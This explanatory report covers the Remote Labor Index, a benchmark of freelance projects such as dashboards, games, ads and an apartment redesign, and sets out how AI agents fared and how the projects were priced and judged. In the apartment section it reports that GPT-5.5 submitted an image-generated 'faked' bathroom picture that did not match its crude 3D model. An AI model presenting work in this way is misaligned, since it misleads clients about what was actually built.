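3D models describe an object's shape, so people can look at it from any side. The building drawings include DWG files, a standard format for plans, in which a builder can measure the actual length of a wall. The file viewer also supports building models that contain walls, doors and windows as separate objects. The interactive projects include websites and playable games, which judges have to try out as well as look at.

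The number of files varies widely between projects. The tree-care advertisement has one input file and one main deliverable. The apartment redesign has 12 input files, and its brief requires at least 27 output files, not counting the images of wall finishes. The 27 files include nine pictures of the bathroom, six furniture layouts and separate plans for the lighting, electrics, toilet and floors.

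Freelancers and agents both need specialist software for this work. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents a computer with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D models and MuseScore for sheet music. These are not always the programs a freelancer would use. Photoshop, for example, does not run on the agents' Linux system, so they have to use GIMP, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

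### Why matching files are difficult

A question with a single text answer can be very hard, but the agent only has to get that one answer right. In the apartment project, all the files have to describe the same apartment. If the agent puts the bathroom door in the wrong place on the floor plan, it may repeat the mistake in the furniture layouts and the lighting plan. If it gets the door right in some files and wrong in others, the client will not know which files are correct.

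If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each file right and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all 27 files right is about 25% (0.95^27). The real odds are not this simple, because judges forgive small faults and one early mistake can spoil many files. But an agent that is good at making individual files can still be bad at completing the whole project.

Human designers can avoid much of this problem by building one 3D model and rendering the pictures from it, so the pictures have the same shapes and measurements as the model. If the client wants a wider window, the designer changes the model and renders the pictures again.

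Agents can do this too, but they sometimes take a shortcut. For the bathroom in the apartment project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was a crude, misshapen block without surface textures.

Scale AI describes a similar failure in a jewellery project, in which the agent was supposed to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. The agent ignored the client's image and generated two new ones. The rings in them did not match, so the images did not show a jeweller which ring to make.

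These mistakes also take more work to notice than a wrong word in a text, because someone has to open the plan, the model and the pictures in different programs and compare them. The Center built an automated judge and found that it rated the newest models much too highly. One reason the Center gives is that AI systems are still weak at operating this kind of software. This weakness also limits agents when they check their own work.

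Scale AI found inconsistencies in 14.8% of the failed attempts it analyzed in 2025. Poor quality and missing files were more common. The figure may be too low because judges were instructed to stop at the first flaw that made the work unusable. A judge who found an empty video, for example, had no reason to compare the remaining files. As agents stop making such basic mistakes, judges will probably notice more inconsistencies.

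The number of files is an imperfect guide to a project's difficulty. A simple website may have a dozen files, but if one of its scripts fails to load, something visibly stops working and the agent has a good chance of noticing. The tree-care advertisement is a single video, but its pictures have to match the voice-over for a full minute. If the animation still shows someone pruning a branch after the narrator has moved on to stump removal, the file will play normally and the agent may not notice the mistake.

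## Example projects from brief to finished work

Mazeika and colleagues include four complete briefs in their paper, for the earbuds, the apartment, a browser game and a data dashboard. The Center for AI Safety has published summaries of the tree-care advertisement and an engagement ring, along with the work three AI models submitted. Brand and Burnham briefly describe a song arrangement. The best published automation rate across the whole index is 15.8%, and most of the published attempts at these seven projects failed.

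Some of the examples took much longer than a typical project. According to Brand and Burnham, freelancers reported 60 hours for the earbuds, 30 for the song and 22 for the apartment, while the median project in the index took 11.5 hours.

### The World Happiness dashboard

The World Happiness Report ranks countries each year by how people rate their own lives. The client in this project wants a web page where visitors can explore why some countries score higher than others, and supplies a single spreadsheet with the scores and the factors behind them.

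The page needs a world map that shades each country by its score and shows the exact value when a visitor points at the country or clicks on it. A more detailed chart, such as stacked bars, must appear beside or below the map. The two must be linked, so that clicking on Finland on the map highlights it in the chart. The client also wants a design that suits the theme of happiness. The freelancer hands in all the code, including any libraries (ready-made code that the page relies on), so that the client can host the page themselves.

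The job takes some programming, design and careful data work. The spreadsheet is the only input file, so the freelancer has to find country outlines elsewhere and match them to the scores. If the map file has "Czechia" and the spreadsheet has "Czech Republic", a simple program will find no match and leave the country blank.

The Washington Post (2026), in *Can AI do your job?*, found that the AI versions of the dashboard looked adequate at first glance but had several faults. Some countries had no data, text overlapped, and some legends had the wrong colours or none. Mismatched names could explain the missing countries, though the newspaper gives no cause. A web developer could probably fix all of this quickly, but the client asked for a map that explains the scores, and clicking on a country with no data gives no explanation.

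AI can succeed at this kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues show a web visualisation by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, that judges accepted in 2025. The caption does not name the project, so it may or may not be the happiness dashboard. (The Washington Post does not say which models made the faulty maps, so a success on the same project would not contradict its account.)

Mazeika and colleagues attribute the success to the fact that simple web visualisations require only code, which AI models write well. The agent can also open the page in a browser and look at it. Following advice from early users of Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had instructed the model to take screenshots of its files and check its code for errors. Looking at its own chart gives an agent a chance to notice overlapping labels. But Mazeika and colleagues add that such visualisations are only a small part of remote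 work.

### Mega Merge, a browser game

A browser game also consists mostly of code, but a screenshot is a poor way to check it. The client for "Mega Merge" wants a variation on the Watermelon Game, a puzzle in which the player drops fruit into a box and two identical fruits that touch turn into a bigger one. The player tries to make the biggest object and score as many points as possible before the box fills up.

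The brief requires objects to fall naturally and bounce a little when they land. The game must run in four named browsers, on phones and computers, with either touch or a mouse. The screen should show the score, the next object, where that object will fall, and buttons to pause and restart. The client wants relaxing background music and separate sounds for dropping and merging. The freelancer delivers the code, images and audio in organized folders, and the game must be smaller than 5 MB so it loads quickly.

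The size limit affects the music most. One minute of uncompressed stereo sound at CD quality takes up about 10 MB, so the freelancer has to compress the music heavily or repeat a short piece. The brief suggests ways to handle the falling objects, including matter.js, a free library that calculates how things move and collide. The freelancer still has to work on how the game feels to play. When two objects merge, the program has to replace them with a larger one, which may overlap its neighbours. The library will then push them apart, sometimes hard enough to throw an object out of the box. Developers usually find and fix such problems by playing the game repeatedly and adjusting it.

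The Center for AI Safety lists playtesting a real-time game among the tasks that a skilled person can do quickly but AI still can't do. This is probably partly because of how agents use a computer. In the Center's 2026 tests, an agent took a screenshot, clicked or typed, and then took another screenshot. An object could fall and bounce between screenshots without the agent seeing it.

The Washington Post reports that AI did better on a web game than on the newspaper's other examples. The best AI version was playable, but the agent had ignored an instruction to give the game a brewing theme. The newspaper does not name the game. It may well be Mega Merge, because Mazeika and colleagues include a brewing-themed game among the examples at the start of their paper. However, the longer brief for Mega Merge does not mention brewing.

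Whichever game it was, a brewery could hardly use it to entertain customers without the theme. But a person could probably swap the pictures in an afternoon, so the agent had arguably done the harder part of the job.

The newspaper also compares costs. A human made the game for $1,485, and the researchers had Claude Sonnet make it for less than $30. The $30 figure matches the spending limit for each AI attempt in the 2025 tests, so the actual cost may have been much lower. But the comparison is a little unfair to the human, whose game had the theme the client asked for.

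### The tree-care advertisement

The client for the tree-care video supplies only a voice recording, so the freelancer has to design all the visuals. The company is called Skyline Tree Services, probably one of the names the researchers made up. The animation should last about 60 seconds, explain trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health, and persuade viewers to trust the company.

The brief specifies flat design (simple shapes with little or no shading), bold lettering, natural colours, icons, smooth transitions and slight movements in the characters. An animator would normally listen to the recording and note when each topic begins, then draw a scene for each topic and time the movements to the words. At 24 frames per second, a minute of video has 1,440 frames. The animator sets the important positions, and the software fills in most of the frames between them.

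Mazeika and colleagues show a 2025 attempt by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of failure. In that round they gave Gemini access to Veo 3, which generates video from written descriptions, and told it to use such tools when a project needed them. Veo 3 makes clips of about eight seconds, so a one-minute advertisement would need around eight of them, all in the same style. Brand and Burnham point out that Veo 3 also tends to get written words wrong, a serious weakness in an advertisement with bold lettering. They argue that the video generator's faults show up in the agent's work, so a bad video is only partly evidence about the model using the generator.

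By July 2026 agents were doing noticeably better. The Center for AI Safety compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and found that the newer models' animations were smoother and followed the voice more closely. The flat style may have helped, because a program can draw simple shapes and lettering exactly. But the Center says even Fable 5's version would not be accepted as finished work.

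In a much easier project, a client wanted two playful still advertisements for a Halloween sale on Facebook, using supplied pictures of recipes. The client specified the wording: "SPOOKTACULAR SALE", 20% off everything on the site, and a coupon code. Manus, a commercial AI agent, completed the project in 2025, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute its success to its use of an image generator.

The Halloween project was easier than the tree-care video for several reasons. It had no movement or sound to get right. The brief fixed the words but left the decoration open, so many arrangements of pumpkins would do. Nobody had to build anything from the pictures, and the two advertisements did not have to match in every detail. The agent's most likely mistake was probably a misspelled word, which is easy to spot in so little text.

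Scale AI concluded from the 2025 results that agents do well at creating something from a simple request, and badly at making complex edits or following a precise brief with many steps. The Halloween project mostly fits this pattern, although the agent had to work the client's recipe pictures into its designs.

### An arrangement of "Singing in the Rain"

The music project asks for a custom arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The client supplies a link to a YouTube recording. The freelancer reported spending 30 hours on the project.

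An arranger starts by working out the melody, chords and rhythm from the recording. They then decide which instrument plays what, and check that each part is within the instrument's range and leaves wind players time to breathe. Some instruments sound at a different pitch from the one written. A standard clarinet, for example, sounds a whole tone lower, so the arranger has to write its part a tone higher to match the other instruments.

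Brand and Burnham do not list the files the freelancer had to deliver. A job like this would usually need a full score and a separate part for each player, perhaps with a recording.

None of the published examples shows an AI attempt at this project, but agents probably struggle with its first step, transcribing the music. The Center for AI Safety lists music transcription, along with playtesting, as work that a skilled professional can do quickly but AI still cannot do. One of the 2025 setups also gave agents special tools for images, speech and video, but none for music. By 2026 they had MuseScore for writing the notes down.

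Agents had already done well on some other audio projects in 2025, making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joining voice recordings to opening and closing music. A client can judge these results just by listening. An AI music generator might produce a pleasant recording of "Singing in the Rain" in a few minutes, but musicians could not play from it unless someone wrote down the notes.

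### An engagement ring with a new stone

In the ring project, the client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners) and wants to see it with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with a point at each end). The only input file is an image with a photograph of the ring and a table of its specifications. The freelancer delivers a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

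The band has to stay the same, but the part that holds the stone can change. An emerald cut usually has a prong, a small metal claw, at each of its four corners. A marquise has two points instead, which chip easily, so jewellers often protect them with V-shaped prongs. The freelancer therefore needs to know something about jewellery as well as how to model a precise shape on a computer. Once the model is right, the two pictures are fairly simple to make, because the freelancer can change the metal's colour and render the ring again. An image generator might change the ring's shape along with its colour.

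That is roughly what went wrong with the mismatched rings in Scale AI's failed jewellery project from 2025, which is probably the same project. The 2026 attempts were clearly better. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all handed in 3D models as well as pictures. The Center for AI Safety considers Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models, but still unprofessional on close examination because of its "low-effort rounded prong design". It does not explain whether the problem was how the prongs looked or how well they would hold the stone. A jeweller would probably have noticed the prongs at once, though a client who glanced at the picture on a phone might have been satisfied.

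### Five earbud animations

The earbuds project also asks for a 3D model, but it must be animated. The client is preparing to market a new design and needs five short videos and 3D models of the earbuds and their charging case. The freelancer reported 60 hours of work, making this one of the longest public projects.

The brief lists four features to show: silicone tips, a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery, a sleek charging case, and left and right markings. There are five videos to make, so the freelancer has to decide what the fifth should show. The client supplies three pictures of the earbuds (back, front and top), one of the replaceable battery, and one of the case.

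The freelancer first combines the flat pictures into one solid shape, guessing at any surface they do not show. The stem must come apart, so the model also needs parts that are hidden when the earbud is closed. The freelancer then makes the silicone look soft and the case look smooth, adds lights and a virtual camera, animates the parts and renders the videos. A mistake in the shape may not show until the earbud turns. Brand and Burnham think fiddly details like these are why the multimedia projects take so long.

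According to The Washington Post, no AI system produced acceptable work on this project in the 2025 tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet made poor 3D models. Manus did not make a 3D model, and its earbuds changed appearance from one video to the next. In a product advertisement, this inconsistency is worse than a slightly ugly picture because customers would not know which earbuds they were buying.

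Graham Neubig, who studies AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that agents often fail because they do not use the tools an expert would. A person would build the earbuds in 3D modelling software and look at them while working. An AI model usually tries to make them by writing code, because its training has prepared it best for text and programming. Code can produce a very precise earbud, but the agent still has to judge whether it looks like the one in the photographs.

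Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers behind the index, gave the newspaper two broader reasons why agents fail. He said they struggle to imagine how an object would look when rotated, and they have no long-term memory, so they cannot learn from feedback over days and weeks. The difficulty with rotation fits the earbuds project well. Memory seems less important there, because the agent works on it only once and gets no client feedback.

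### The apartment

The apartment redesign took 22 hours, about a third of the time reported for the earbuds, but it was the most expensive of the ten public projects. The client asked for three bathroom designs, six ways to arrange the furniture, and technical plans for the final arrangement, which the designer picks.

The client supplies a cadastral plan, an official drawing that records a property's boundaries and rooms. Each room is marked with a number and its area in square metres. The client also supplies an enlarged plan of the bathroom, several photographs of the bathroom, and a sheet with extra measurements for the bathroom, living room and veranda.

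The brief requires at least 27 files:

| Part of the job | What the designer delivers | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Existing apartment | A clean scale drawing traced from the official plan, as a DWG and a PDF | 2 |
| Bathroom pictures | At least three views of each of the three designs, including one from above | 9 |
| Bathroom material boards | One sheet per design, with the pictures and samples of the finishes | 3 |
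| Bathroom 3D model | An editable file and a copy that other programs can open, with textures | 2 |
| Furniture layouts | Six PDF plans, and one DWG containing all six | 7 |
| Final layout | Separate plans for ceilings and lighting, electrical equipment, toilet installation and floor finishes | 4 |

The total would be higher if the designer made a separate 3D model for each bathroom. The client also wants a high-resolution image of every wall finish, and the number of those depends on the designs.

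Among the technical plans, the lighting plan must give the height of each ceiling and lamp. The electrical plan shows outlets, switches and appliance connections, but not the wiring, which an electrician handles. The floor plan marks where one material meets another. The new toilet hangs on the wall, so its plan must show the plasterboard box around the parts behind it, with horizontal measurements.

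The designer therefore needs to know how to draw accurately, arrange a room, build a 3D model and prepare plans that tradespeople can use. They must also convert units, because the official plan is metric but the client wants feet and inches on the furniture layouts and the toilet plan.

The tracing is a sensible place to start, and the worst place for a mistake, because nearly everything else depends on the position of the walls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bathroom is 2.4 metres long but an agent reads the length as 2.1 metres. The end wall in its tracing is now 30 centimetres too close. If there is another room behind that wall, it becomes 30 centimetres too long, and all six furniture layouts may show a cupboard where it will not fit.

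The misplaced wall causes different errors in the technical plans. If the toilet plan gives a distance from that wall, a plumber who measures from the real wall will put the toilet 30 centimetres out of place. A lamp in the middle of the drawn ceiling will hang 15 centimetres off centre. The floor appears to cover 3.78 square metres instead of 4.32, so anyone who orders tiles from the drawing will buy one eighth too few. The room is also too short in the 3D model, so the agent may leave out a cabinet that would have fitted. That affects the nine bathroom pictures and the three boards that reuse them. All 27 files now contain the mistake, and only the images of the wall finishes are unaffected.

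An agent could catch this error by multiplying the length and width of the bathroom in its tracing and comparing the result with the area printed on the client's official plan. The two might not match exactly, because a real room can have an alcove or a pipe in the corner, but a difference of one eighth should make the agent measure again. According to the brief, the contractor will also verify all dimensions on site, so a builder might discover the short wall before installing anything. The designer could then correct the tracing and update the other files.

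The repair is much harder if the files were never connected. For GPT-5.5's bathroom in 2026, the attractive picture came from an image generator, not from the crude 3D model, so nothing ensured that the convincing basin in the picture would fit in the client's room. If the client had approved the picture, the designer would have had no matching model to use for the next drawing.

The Center for AI Safety calls the picture "faked" but does not report whether GPT-5.5 told the client how it made the picture, which would matter in judging how dishonest this was.

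The Center found that the newer models drew more accurate floor plans and built more detailed 3D models, with Fable 5 the best of the three. The Center's comments suggest that the underlying drawings improved as well as the pictures, but not enough for a client to accept the work.

Even tracing a floor plan has been difficult for AI. The Washington Post shows a project in which the client wanted a digital version of a hand-drawn plan. The human's version looked professional. The best AI system's plan looked plausible but had much less detail, and the newspaper found it was completely wrong when compared with the original drawing.

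## What the projects cost and how long they took

The median project in the index cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours. The averages Mazeika and colleagues report are much higher, at $632.60 and 28.9 hours, because a few very large projects raise them.

| | Cost | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $200 | 11.5 hours |
| Mean (average) | $632.60 | 28.9 hours |
| Largest project | $22,500 | 450 hours |
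| Projects with a known figure | 95% | 84% |
| Stated total | $143,991 | "over 6,000 hours" |

The median project in the index cost $200 and took a little over 11 hours, according to Scale AI's announcement. Some summaries describe the projects as $10,000 jobs that take 100 hours. The mistake seems to come from a caption in the paper that describes the top of the range, giving costs "reaching over $10,000" and completion times "reaching over 100 hours".

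The larger figures are not typical, which matters when interpreting the scores. The agents of 2025 failed at most of the jobs that a small business might order for a couple of hundred dollars, as well as at huge commissions that would keep a professional busy for weeks.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The median price is the price of the middle project when the projects are sorted by price. The mean is the sum of all the prices divided by the number of projects, so an expensive project can raise it a lot while hardly affecting the median.

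Prices are known for about 228 projects. The most expensive cost $22,500, nearly as much as the average freelancer in the study had earned on Upwork in total. Without it, the mean price would be about $535, roughly $100 lower, but the median would still be about $200.

The median project takes about a day and a half of full-time work, well below the mean of 28.9 hours, but people often treat the mean as typical. Brand and Burnham, for example, describe the index as a test of projects that take humans "several days", and call the 30-hour arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" about average. Both descriptions fit the mean, but that arrangement probably took longer than three quarters of the projects.

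Mazeika and colleagues describe both cost and time as roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. On a logarithmic scale, $20 and $2,000 are equally far from the median of $200, because each differs from it by a factor of ten. About as many projects should therefore cost less than $20 as cost more than $2,000. But the expensive projects are much further from the median in dollars, which is why the mean is so high.

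This pattern is common when several factors multiply to determine the size of a job. An animator who makes five videos instead of one, each with twice as much detail, may have ten times as much work. A job can also be very small if the client orders less of everything, but its price cannot fall below zero.

The fit is imperfect because the real distributions have peaks at round numbers. Freelancers often rounded their answers, and fixed-price jobs tend to have round prices. The Center for AI Safety later called the distribution of completion times a "clean" log-normal, which is slightly stronger than the paper's wording.

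### How rare the large projects are

Mazeika and colleagues do not give the number of projects above $10,000 or 100 hours, but the means and medians are enough for a rough estimate. In a log-normal distribution, the ratio between the mean and the median depends only on how spread out the values are:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

Here e is about 2.718, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms (ln) of the values, a measure of their spread. Rearranging the formula gives σ = √(2 × ln(mean ÷ median)). The next step is to find how many σ the threshold is above the median, then look up how much of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

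| Step | Cost above $10,000 | Time above 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ÷ median | 632.60 ÷ 200 = 3.163 | 28.9 ÷ 11.5 = 2.513 |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 1.151 | 0.922 |
| σ: double it and take the square root | 1.518 | 1.358 |
| Threshold ÷ median | 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 | 100 ÷ 11.5 = 8.70 |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 3.912 | 2.163 |
| Divide by σ | 2.58 | 1.59 |
| Share of a bell curve beyond this point | 0.5% | 5.6% |
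| Number of projects | about 1 of 228 | about 11 of 202 |

By this estimate, about a dozen projects took more than 100 hours and about one cost more than $10,000, possibly the $22,500 project.

Based on the same curves, about two thirds of the projects should cost between $44 and $912, and about two thirds should take between 3 and 45 hours. Roughly 14% should cost more than $1,000, and only about 22% should cost more than the mean. 18% should take longer than a 40-hour working week.

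Some of the best-known examples are unusually large. The web game in The Washington Post, which a human made for $1,485, probably cost more than nine in ten of the projects. The earbuds project took 60 hours, probably longer than almost nine in ten. Journalists and researchers have good reason to show elaborate projects, since they make better pictures, but readers may think the other projects are larger than they are.

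An estimate like this is least reliable at the extremes, where it depends on a few projects. The largest known values provide a partial check. If the curves were exactly right, there would be about a one in five chance that any of 228 projects would cost $22,500 or more, and about an even chance that any of 202 would take 450 hours or more. The most expensive project cost a bit more than expected, but not enough to show that the curve is wrong.

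The total price also limits how many projects could have cost more than $10,000, regardless of the curve. The priced projects cost $143,991 in total. One cost $22,500 and half cost at least $200 each, which leaves enough money for at most ten more above $10,000. Fewer than 5% of the projects could therefore have cost that much. The equivalent limit for time is much looser, at about 48 of 202 projects above 100 hours, so the estimate of a dozen such projects depends more on the shape of the curve.

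### How the researchers got the figures

For the vast majority of projects, the professional who made the human deliverable reported both the cost and the time. Mazeika and colleagues define cost as either what the professional earned for the project or their estimate of a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. Completion time is the number of hours the professional spent on the project.

The price a client paid can differ from a freelancer's estimate of a fair price. A freelancer might have accepted $100 for a logo to win a new client but consider $300 fair for the same work. Someone who put an animation online may never have tried to sell it. The researchers say that the costs are accurate because they are often what a client paid, but that reason doesn't apply to the estimates. Brand and Burnham write that clients were billed an average of about $600, which counts the estimates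 as payments.

Some people gave a range, and the Remote Labor Index used the midpoint, so 10 to 40 hours would become 25. This is reasonable, but it tends to be slightly high for quantities that vary by multiplication. The midpoint by ratio would be 20 hours, which is twice the lower figure and half the upper one.

The paper also does not specify whether completion time includes reading the client's messages and making changes the client asked for, each of which may take a designer an afternoon. If it does, the hours cover work that an agent in the test never has to do.

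The researchers know the cost of about 228 projects and how long about 202 took. About 12 projects (5%) have neither figure, so about 26 have a cost but no time. The researchers kept the 12 in the index because of their high quality.

Most of the missing figures must be for work bought from freelancers, because the researchers accepted work found online only if its creator supplied both the time and the value. Many of the times are probably missing because freelancers on fixed-price contracts don't need to record their hours. The true median time for the whole index is a little below 11.5 hours if the jobs with missing times were shorter than the others, or a little above if they were longer.

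### Whether the reported figures are accurate

Mazeika and colleagues write that they used self-reported times "to ensure economic accuracy". The professionals are the best people to ask, but their answers can't ensure accuracy because many were remembering jobs from several years earlier. Someone who made a brochure in 2021 can probably look up the payment, but may have to guess whether the work took eight hours or fourteen.

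Freelancers may understate their hours by forgetting time spent on discarded drafts, or overstate them to make the work seem more substantial. The paper does not mention comparing their reports with Upwork's payment records or time logs.

The main evidence in favour of the figures is that cost and time rise together. The researchers found a correlation of 0.785 between them on logarithmic scales, where 0 would mean no straight-line relationship and 1 would mean that all the points lay exactly on a rising line. Differences in time therefore account for about 62% of the variation in cost on these scales (0.785 squared). Brand and Burnham acknowledge that the hours may be biased, but think the correlation suggests the hours are "somewhat realistic".

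The correlation suggests that people were not answering at random. A project with a reported time of 60 hours was very probably a bigger job than one with a reported time of six. But the correlation is little evidence of whether the 60 hours were really 40 or 80. If every freelancer had reported twice the true time, correcting the times would move every point on the graph by the same distance and leave the correlation at 0.785, but the median would fall to less than six hours.

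The cost and time figures may also not be independent. A freelancer who usually charges $20 an hour might remember earning $300 for a job but not how long it took, and so divide $300 by $20 and report 15 hours. Someone estimating a fair price for unpaid work might instead multiply 15 hours by $20 and report $300. In both cases, the cost and time fit together perfectly because the person calculated one from the other.

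A high correlation is also easier to get when projects differ greatly in size. Reporting 20 hours for a 10-hour job doubles its length, but the job still looks fairly small on a scale that extends to 450 hours. The figures are probably good enough to tell small projects from large ones, but much less reliable for comparing an 11-hour job with a 14-hour one.

Errors in the hours do not affect the automation rate. The Center for AI Safety found that agents do not do worse on longer projects, so the hours do not show how hard a project is for AI.

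### Checking the totals

The total price of $143,991 is consistent with the other figures. About 228 projects at a mean of $632.60 each would cost $144,233, which is $242 more.

The stated total of "over 6,000" hours is inconsistent with the other figures. If 84% of the 240 projects have a known time, about 202 projects at a mean of 28.9 hours add up to about 5,800 hours. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because even the highest values that would round to 84% and 28.9 give less than 5,900 hours.

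To pass 6,000 hours, the researchers would need about 208 projects with known times. They may have calculated the total before removing the last few projects, since the numbers they give for each source add up to 247, and 84% of 247 is almost exactly 208. If so, the total price must have come from a later version, because it fits 240 projects and not 247. They may also have filled in the missing times with estimates. The stated total hours are at most a few percent too high.

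The total price matters more because the researchers use it to calculate "dollars earned," which Scale AI lists as one of the index's four main measures. An agent that completes a project is credited with what the human version cost. Projects without a known price are left out of this measure, so completing one can raise an agent's automation rate but not its dollars earned.

The $22,500 project makes up about 16% of the total. An agent that completed only this project would earn 16% of the money with an automation rate of 0.4%. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the priced projects, 114 in all, would have an automation rate of almost 48% but earn at most about $22,800, since none of them cost more than about $200.

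The 2025 results show a milder mismatch between the number of projects completed and the money earned. Grok 4, from the company xAI, completed five projects worth $858 in total, while OpenAI's GPT-5 completed four and earned $1,180. Manus completed the most projects, six, and earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of all the projects. The projects it completed were worth less than $300 each on average, or slightly more if one of them had no price.

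Mazeika and colleagues use the same prices to measure how much AI could reduce the cost of buying the whole collection, which they call autoflation. For each project, they take the cheapest acceptable version, whether a human or an AI made it, and compare the total with what the humans charged. If an agent could complete the most expensive project for $30, the total would fall by about 16%, even if AI failed at every other project.

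### Pay per hour

Dividing the mean cost by the mean time gives about $22 an hour, while dividing the median cost by the median time gives about $17. The first figure is roughly the hourly pay for all the work combined, so long projects affect it more. For the second, the median cost and median time may come from different projects. Neither figure is exact, because about 26 projects are included in the cost figures but not the time figures.

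Hourly pay probably varied a lot between projects. If cost and time follow the log-normal curves and have a correlation of 0.785, about two thirds of the projects paid between $7 and $45 an hour. The paper does not specify whether the prices are before or after Upwork's fee.

The freelancers' work histories on Upwork suggest lower pay, about $10 an hour, calculated by dividing their average earnings by their average hours. The true figure could be even lower if the earnings include fixed-price jobs but the hours do not.

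The gap has several possible explanations. Freelancers may have offered the researchers their better-paid work, or underestimated how long it took. The estimated prices for unpaid work may be too high, and the people who supplied work from the internet may charge more than the Upwork recruits. The histories also include freelancers whose samples the researchers rejected, and a few people with thousands of hours at low rates could lower the average. The gap is a reason not to treat $22 as the going rate for this kind of work, though it does not prove that the reported costs or times are wrong.

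Mazeika and colleagues used what each project cost when the freelancer finished it and did not adjust for inflation. They conclude that these costs probably understate what the work is worth today.

US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between late 2020 and late 2025, so a $200 project finished five years before the study would cost about $250 if its price had kept up with inflation. The adjustment would be smaller for most projects. But consumer prices are only a rough guide to freelance rates, and some kinds of work may have become cheaper as more people offered to do them or as better software made them quicker.

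## How AI agents attempted the projects and which they completed

In 2025 the best of six AI agents completed 6 of the 240 projects. By November 2026 the best agent had completed 99, or 41.3%. The projects stayed the same, but the researchers gave later agents much more time, money and software, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

### What the agents received in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Grok 4 from xAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Manus. ChatGPT agent and Manus are products that come with their own tools. The other four are models, so each needed a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, files, instructions and limits.

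Every agent received the brief, the input files, and a list of the file formats that the judges' viewer could open. The prompt limited each agent to making what the brief described and included the instruction "Do not ask any questions," so the agent had to guess if a brief was ambiguous.

| Setup | Agents | How the agent worked |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own product | Manus, ChatGPT agent | With the product's built-in tools |
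| OpenHands | Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 | By typing commands, with extra tools for generating images, speech and video |
| Scale AI's computer-use scaffold | Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 (second run) | With a mouse, keyboard and screenshots on a Linux desktop, as well as commands |

GPT-5 appears twice because the researchers tested it with and without a desktop. It completed four projects by typing commands alone and two when it could also click on a desktop, and the main results use the better score. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a desktop, though a difference of two projects could easily be luck. The researchers had also tried a version of Gemini built for computer use, which struggled because Google had tuned it to work only inside a web browser.

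The computer-use scaffold ended a session after one hour by default. Brand and Burnham say this limit also applied to OpenHands, and that neither setup had much of the relevant software installed. They concluded that the first scores probably understated what the models could do. An hour is less restrictive for an AI than for a person, since a model can write a page of code in seconds, but rendering a 3D animation can take a computer hours whether an AI or a person designed it.

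The researchers capped spending at $30 per project, but the average attempt cost $2.34 and none reached the cap, so money didn't limit the agents. Some may have run out of time, but others presumably handed in work that a freelancer would have kept improving. The Center for AI Safety later observed that agents tend to overrate their own work.

The six sets of work also came from different months. Manus produced a few of its files in September 2025 but most in June, before OpenAI released GPT-5 or Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

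### How people judged the work

The judges studied the brief, the input files and the human deliverable, then opened the agent's files for comparison. They gave each attempt a score from 1 to 3, with a written reason:

- **1:** The work does not satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's or is much lower in quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
- **2:** The work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
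- **3:** The work meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's.

A score of 2 or 3 counts as completing the project. Three people judged each attempt independently, and the majority decided. However, a caption in the paper lists "2 to 3 evaluations" per project, so the researchers may have skipped the third judge when the first two agreed.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed checklists, but an attempt could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. A logo might have the right name, colours and file format and still be one that no business would use. They therefore asked evaluators to judge each attempt as a whole.

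Judges had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average. That is enough time to notice that a video is blank, but would be very little for approving an apartment redesign with 27 files. The researchers expected judging to take longer, and judges to disagree more, as AI work improved. Brand and Burnham wanted to know more about what stops judges from rating work on superficial qualities, since the researchers' main safeguard was telling judges to think like a reasonable client.

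The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Because nearly all the attempts failed, this is weak evidence that the judges could agree on which of the better attempts deserved to pass. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The researchers rechecked every attempt that the judges had accepted, which was manageable because there were so few. To look for good work that the judges had wrongly rejected, two researchers examined one attempt from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found none.

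From that result, Mazeika and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that judges wrongly rejected at most 5.8% of attempts. Because the agents' scores are so low, an error rate of 5.8% would change them considerably. Manus failed 234 projects, and if judges had been wrong about 5.8% of those, it would have completed about 20 projects instead of 6. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule it out.

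### Money and relative quality

Besides the automation rate and dollars earned, the researchers report autoflation, the percentage fall in the cost of the whole collection when AI does what it can more cheaply:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A₁, A₂, …) ÷ Σ H

Here H is the human price of a project, A₁, A₂ and so on are the costs of running each AI agent on it, and Σ means adding up over all projects. If an agent fails, its cost counts as infinite, so the human price stands. Three invented projects show how this works with a single agent:

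| Project | Human price | Cost of running the agent | Did the agent succeed? | Cheapest acceptable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $200 | $4 | Yes | $4 |
| Animated video | $780 | $6 | No | $780 |
| Short sound clip | $20 | $25 | Yes | $20 |
| Total | $1,000 | | | $804 |

The total falls from $1,000 to $804, so autoflation is 19.6%. The agent completed two of the three projects, for an automation rate of 67%, and earned $220. The sound clip adds nothing to autoflation because the human was cheaper.

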